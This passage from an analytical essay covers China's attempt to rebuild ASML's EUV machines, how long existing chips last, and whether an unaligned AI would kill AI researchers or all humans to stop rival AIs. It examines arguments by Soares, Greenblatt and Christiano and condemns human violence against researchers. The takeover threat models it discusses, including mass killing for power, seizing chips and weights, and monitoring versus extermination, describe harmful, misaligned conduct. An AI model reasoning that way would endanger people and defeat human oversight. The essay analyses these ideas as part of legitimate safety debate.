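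Besides drawing on the engineers' memories, the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera over each desk records their work, and they earn a bonus if they succeed. The graduates are gaining tacit knowledge through practice rather than from people who already have it, and the recordings may preserve some of it for others. But two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

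The Chinese government wants the prototype to make chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. That would be five years after the prototype, whereas ASML needed eighteen. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that the Chinese "aren't starting from zero" because commercial EUV already exists. They know the method works, which ASML had to find out. But the five-year figure is a forecast, and forecasts for difficult machines often slip.

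Others expect a much longer wait. Jacobs points out in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* that the know-how is spread among the staff of ASML's many suppliers and research partners. Someone who worked at ASML may know exactly what a mirror has to do but not know how to make one. This fits what Reuters heard, that the prototype lags mainly because the team cannot get optics like those from Zeiss. The British who came home from Los Alamos had the same trouble with the bomb's parts.

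In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a 15-watt EUV light source and said it needed three to five more years to bring it to market. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the output is comparable to that of Western sources from 2007 to 2012, though the company seems to measure it at a point that gives a higher figure. Experts in The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years, and one suggested that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States to relax its restrictions. ASML's chief executive said that China still had a "very, very long way" to go, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*, but he was speaking to investors, who would not want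 to hear that a competitor was close.

China has got further with the previous type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing them and planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Even China's DUV machines may not be wholly home-grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reported a Financial Times finding that the leading model contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

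China's experience suggests that a few veterans, some old parts and plenty of money are enough to build a prototype within about six years, and that a machine fit for production takes another three to ten years or more. This is an imperfect guide to what would happen if ASML's own engineers died. Their successors would have complete machines, ASML's files and suppliers willing to help, all of which China lacks, but they would have no veterans. If the suppliers' specialists had died too, the successors would also have to relearn how to make the mirrors, which is where the Chinese project is stuck.

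### How long the existing chips would last

While the successors were relearning all this, they could use existing chips, which last for years. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, but servers can stay in use longer. In 2023, Google and Microsoft were still renting out the K80, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2014.

Chips fail sooner when they run hard. BLOOM's developers used 384 GPUs and lost one or two a week, which would be between 14% and 27% of the total over a year. Engineers can repair some failed GPUs, though, and new equipment often fails more than equipment that has been running for a while. If a constant share *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, the share left after *n* years is (1 − *f*)^*n*.

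| Share failing each year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 72% | 44% | 20% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 6% |

The effect depends on what people want the chips for. A group with 1,000 GPUs that lost a quarter of them every year would still have about 18 after fourteen years, and Meta's OPT-175B needed only 16 to run. Training a leading model takes many thousands at once, so people would lose the ability to do that much sooner. The decline would probably be uneven. Old chips may start to fail faster, but owners can run them more gently or strip broken machines for parts, as NNSA did with old bombs.

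Chip production would probably not stop completely if the people who build EUV machines were killed. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, but they make fairly advanced chips on DUV machines by printing a single layer in several exposures. They have also kept older ASML machines running with refurbished parts, and Jacobs reports that this has slightly improved their yields. Other factories could use the same methods to make slower chips at a higher cost, for as long as they could keep their DUV machines working.

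## Would an unaligned AI stop rivals by killing AI researchers?

Governments have killed scientists to hold back another state's weapons programme. Some people who study the dangers of AI think that a powerful unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would have a similar motive for killing humans, because humans could build a rival AI. The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

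Soares gives the argument in a few sentences in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another if nobody stopped them. They might be no match for the first one themselves, but their next creation could be. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to make everything it owns safe against whatever they built next. In full, the argument runs:

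1. People who have built one powerful AI can build another.
2. A second powerful AI could compete with the first for resources or get in the way of its goals.
3. If the people able to build the second AI were gone, nobody would build it.
4. Killing those people would cost the first AI less than watching them or defending itself against the new AI.
5. An AI that did not care about people would therefore gain by killing them.

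By "those people", Soares means all of humanity, so he doesn't have to defend the claim about missing experts. If the phrase meant only the researchers who know how to build advanced AI, the argument would be more interesting and closer to what happened in Iran, but it would depend on whether killing experts removes a capability.

He has other reasons to expect an indifferent AI to kill everyone. It could burn living things for energy, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. So people would not be safe even if the argument about rivals failed. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours, or prevent any from ever existing, including civilisations on other planets.

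All of this assumes an AI that can kill on a huge scale and is indifferent to the people it kills. Soares says his post does not argue for the indifference. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for the legal site Lawfare, treated its wider case as unproven. But the claim about experts can be examined separately by supposing that such an AI exists.

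### What would be left without the researchers

Building a rival AI takes people who can train models, the weights of existing models and the papers and code that explain them, chips, and chip factories. The table below shows what the survivors could do if some of these were missing. It rests on four assumptions.

- The survivors include capable engineers who want to build a rival, have electricity, and can open the files.
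- They work on all the missing parts at the same time, so the slowest missing part sets the delay. If one job had to wait for another, the delays would add up.
- The relearning times are the rough ones suggested by earlier cases: one to three years to form a team that can train large models, and about a decade or more to recreate the most advanced chipmaking machines.
- The AI does nothing to interfere with the recovery. This is unrealistic, but it separates the effect of the deaths from the effect of everything else the AI might do.

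| What survives | A rival as good as existing models | A better one |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, weights and papers, and researchers | Run at once | Trained after some months |
| Chips, weights and papers, but no researchers | Run at once | Trained after one to three years, or sooner if existing models can help |
| Chips and researchers, but no weights or papers | Retrained after some months | Later, once the researchers have caught up |
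| Chips, but no researchers, weights or papers | Built only after long relearning, probably more than three years | Later still |
| Chip factories, but no chips | Nothing until the factories have made enough chips, then as in the rows above | The same |
| Neither chips nor chip factories | Built only after long relearning, perhaps ten years or more, whatever else survives | Later still |

The estimate of one to three years comes from teams that could read published papers, so a team without papers would probably need longer. In the rows where chips survive, losing the factories makes no difference at first, but the survivors can't replace chips that fail. If a quarter of the chips failed each year and nobody repaired any, 42% would be left after three years of relearning, perhaps too few to train a leading model.

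If only the researchers die, survivors can still run the models they already had. The deaths would slow the development of better models but would not remove rivals that already exist as files. Those files might include earlier versions of the unaligned AI, saved during its training. Survivors could fine-tune such a copy to pursue other goals. Even if they did it badly and produced a second unaligned AI, it would still be a rival to the first.

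Surviving model weights matter less if the unaligned AI is far stronger than any of those models. An AI that had improved itself rapidly might not be threatened by last year's open-weight models. The surviving people would then need to train a better model, and the researchers' deaths would slow them down.

How long the killings would delay rivals depends on what the surviving models can do. An AI able to carry out such an attack would presumably be much better at research than the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. If open-weight models were still only some months behind the best closed ones, the survivors would have models nearly as good at AI research as the attacker. The capability would then depend on human experts less than it ever had by the time an AI could kill them.

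### How long a delay would have to last

The strongest reply is that a short delay might be all the AI needs. It would not have to stop a rival for ever, only until it was too strong for a new rival to threaten. That is a reasonable point, and three quantities show when it holds:

- *L* is the time people would need to build a dangerous rival if the researchers lived.
- *D* is the extra time that the researchers' deaths would add.
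- *T* is the time the first AI needs to become secure.

Killing the researchers then changes the outcome only if

*L* < *T* < *L* + *D*

If an unaligned AI could become secure before people could build a rival, it would have no need to kill researchers to stop one. If it needed longer than the time to build a rival plus the delay caused by the deaths, the rival would arrive in time anyway. Suppose that people need six months to build a rival and that the deaths would add two years. The killings would then matter only to an AI that needed between six months and two and a half years to become secure. If surviving models could do most of the research and cut the added delay to six months, the range would shrink to between six months and a year. If an existing model could already serve as the rival, there would be no building time and no added delay, so the killings would achieve nothing.

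The numbers are only an illustration, and neither *D* nor *T* is fixed. An attack might lengthen *D* by frightening people away from AI research, although the evidence from Iran on whether killings deter recruits is mixed. It might also lengthen *T*, because it would show everyone that the AI was dangerous, and governments that had been arguing about the risk might start switching off data centres. Similarly, Fakhrizadeh's death seems to have hastened a harder nuclear policy in Iran.

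Soares expects an AI to pull ahead of its rivals quickly. Under his post, he explained that he did not foresee long fights over resources because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. But the faster an AI pulls ahead, the weaker its motive to kill researchers to stop rivals, since an AI that becomes unbeatable in weeks has little need to kill people who would take months to build anything.

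### Controlling the chips or killing far more people

Killing researchers would therefore not give an AI lasting security. It could instead take control of the chips and weights, which does not require any deaths, or kill so many people that nobody was left to learn the skills.

The table suggests that control would work better than killing researchers. Weights are useless without chips, which Yudkowsky himself calls the limiting resource for AI in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He proposes a treaty under which governments would gather specialised AI chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If governments could prevent a superintelligence from being built this way, an existing superintelligence could presumably stop rivals the same way, and probably more thoroughly.

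Several critics of Soares think an AI would need few resources to keep people under control. One commenter under his post estimated that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would use little energy compared with what those humans get from their food. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued there that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year.

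Soares had anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that monitoring has to keep working while clever people try to defeat it, whereas killing them ends the problem: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He is right that killing everyone is more certain. But the people under guard would have to evade the monitors while obtaining thousands of chips or rebuilding an industry that took decades to develop.

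He thinks the AI would kill everyone. Because dead experts can be replaced, an attacker has reason to target their possible successors too, as when the attackers' aims widened in Iran, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point short of the whole species. The argument is consistent, but it no longer depends on anything about expertise, since it does not matter how much of a skill was tacit if everyone is dead. The history of lost skills is therefore not evidence for or against it.

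Controlling people and killing them would both take a very powerful AI little effort, so small preferences could decide between the two. Christiano thinks the outcome depends mainly on these preferences, because many plausible AIs would care at least slightly about the civilisation that made them, one way or the other. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it. In 2024 a post on the same forum, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, still described their disagreement as unresolved.

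### Greenblatt's estimate and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if unaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt estimated about a 15% chance that industrial growth run by AIs would cause extinction, for example by wrecking the climate and the oceans. An active wish to harm people adds about 4 percentage points, and killing to win or keep power, which includes killing to prevent a rival, adds about 5. So even someone who accepts his overall figure for extinction should attribute only about a fifth of it to killing for power. In a later reply, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people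 from about 25% to about 35%.

However, slight kindness toward humans would do less to stop an AI from killing for power than to prevent deaths from industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive during an industrial expansion would delay it by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so an AI that cared about humans even a little might accept the delay. But the same AI might still kill people if their deaths noticeably improved its chance of securing power. He expects more killing from weaker AIs, which would have a harder time securing power without it. The argument that an AI would kill researchers to stop rivals is therefore most convincing for an AI strong enough to attack humanity but too weak to ignore it.

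One reader of the notes thought this was by far the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry that people might launch missiles, sabotage it or build a competing AI. The reader thought such an AI could leave people alive only if it became so powerful so quickly that they posed no threat at all, a scenario Greenblatt and others consider unlikely. In the terms used above, the reader was describing an AI with a long *T*.

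Greenblatt replied that an AI could build up power gradually, and that mass killing along the way would provoke stronger resistance and make the outcome less predictable. In AI 2027, a fictional account of an AI takeover, he thought the killing at the end made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects and that killing earlier would not have helped them. He also compared a takeover to a coup, since plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Other readers answered that plotters spare people because they want subjects to rule, and an AI might have no use for subjects. Greenblatt pointed out that some countries live on mineral wealth and need few of their citizens. One reader responded that the rulers of such countries still fear sanctions for mass murder.

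The comparison with a coup is weak evidence either way, because everyone who has carried out a coup still needed other people. But Greenblatt's point about resistance does not depend on that comparison. Killing researchers before an AI has won is risky because it alerts everyone else, and once the AI has won, it has other ways to stop a rival. There may be a period in between when killing them would help the AI, but neither side has shown how long that period would last.

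### Human labour and other AIs

An AI that killed people might lose the workers who made its chips, generated its electricity and carried out repairs. Most of them would survive if it killed only AI researchers, but they might refuse to work for it. Killing everyone would stop the factories unless machines could already run them.

Soares assumes that a sufficiently capable AI would stop needing people once it could make better workers out of the same matter. He adds in a footnote that it might act sooner, "so that we don't create other AIs". But the danger from human-built rivals is greatest early on, when the AI still depends on human labour, and has probably faded by the time robots can do the work. An AI that kills people too early could be left with failing chips and nobody able to make new ones.

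The reader who expected extinction placed it after people or the AI had built enough robots. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period. The AI could then use persuasion and bargaining, such as paying a company to stop a project, convincing a government that a competitor's model was dangerous, or offering researchers better jobs. These methods aim to change what skilled people choose to do, without anyone having to lose a skill.

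The most serious rivals may also be other AIs. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Several AIs might compete to grow faster or seize resources, and one that moved a few days sooner could end up with a much larger share. He and Soares disagree about how easily a single AI could get far enough ahead to make such a conflict short. If Christiano is right, killing AI researchers would not stop the most important competitors, which would already be running. Humans might still die in large numbers, but as a side effect of the fighting rather than because of their expertise.

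In 2026 several AI companies were releasing models of similar strength within months of one another, which fits his account better than one with a single AI and a few experts who could build the next. That situation could change if one system began improving itself much faster than the rest.

### People who consider violence against researchers

Some critics of the AI safety movement make a similar argument about humans, claiming that anyone who truly believed AI could kill everyone would attack the people building it. Advocates of a halt to AI development reject this because such attacks are wrong and would fail.

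In 2026, somebody attacked the head of an AI company with a Molotov cocktail. Yudkowsky responded to the wider argument over such attacks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that no single researcher holds the secret to building a superintelligence. If the person about to make the next discovery died by accident, somebody else would make another a few months later. Companies would replace an executive who left, and if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips. He argued that closing 5% of AI research would only postpone the same outcome, not save 5% of the lives at stake. The delay would be less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

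The table supports him. Violence by individuals would leave the weights, papers, chips and almost all of the researchers in place. It would cause less delay than the table gives for losing every expert, because thousands of people in many countries share the knowledge and are training others. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes the same point, and adds that attacks would probably move talent and money to more secure places without changing the direction of the work. The post also warns that, by turning to violence, a movement whose strength lies in research and argument would enter a physical fight with states and large companies and lose.

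Others expect violence to make things worse. *You can't trust violence*, written by an advocate of reducing AI risk, argues that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It could also lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements much harder. The writer counts attacks on property as violence because they can escalate and hurt people.

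There is some evidence that peaceful movements do better in general. The advocate cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often, but notes that they studied campaigns for independence or regime change, so it is unclear how well the finding carries over. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay summarised a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled experiments where people read news articles about protests. Articles about peaceful protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and articles about violent protest had no clear effect. Other readers thought that such studies miss some effects of violence and that journals may prefer to publish such results. The case against attacking AI researchers already follows from how widely the capability is spread, so it does not depend on these studies.

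Yudkowsky wants governments to act instead, through a treaty that applies everywhere. He admits that this involves force, and that states might, as a last resort, have to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this from individual violence because people can know the law in advance and avoid the force by obeying, which they can't do if any stranger might decide to attack them. One reader fairly objected that a state's force is not always predictable or just, but that does not justify private attacks.

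Arguments about effectiveness have a weakness, because they seem to leave open what somebody should do if an attack would work. One commenter, uneasy about this, recalled that when people asked Yudkowsky about it, he denied implying that terrorism would then be worth it and pointed to his earlier writing on why good ends do not justify such means among humans. The same commenter said others in the field had stated outright that trying to murder an AI executive is evil for the same reasons that murder usually is. *Terrorism is bad actually*, by nablatheta, reports that the AI safety people the writer knew all condemned violence, though they disagree about much else. The post objects to violence on moral and practical grounds, and on the principle that people in a civilised society settle conflicts with words.
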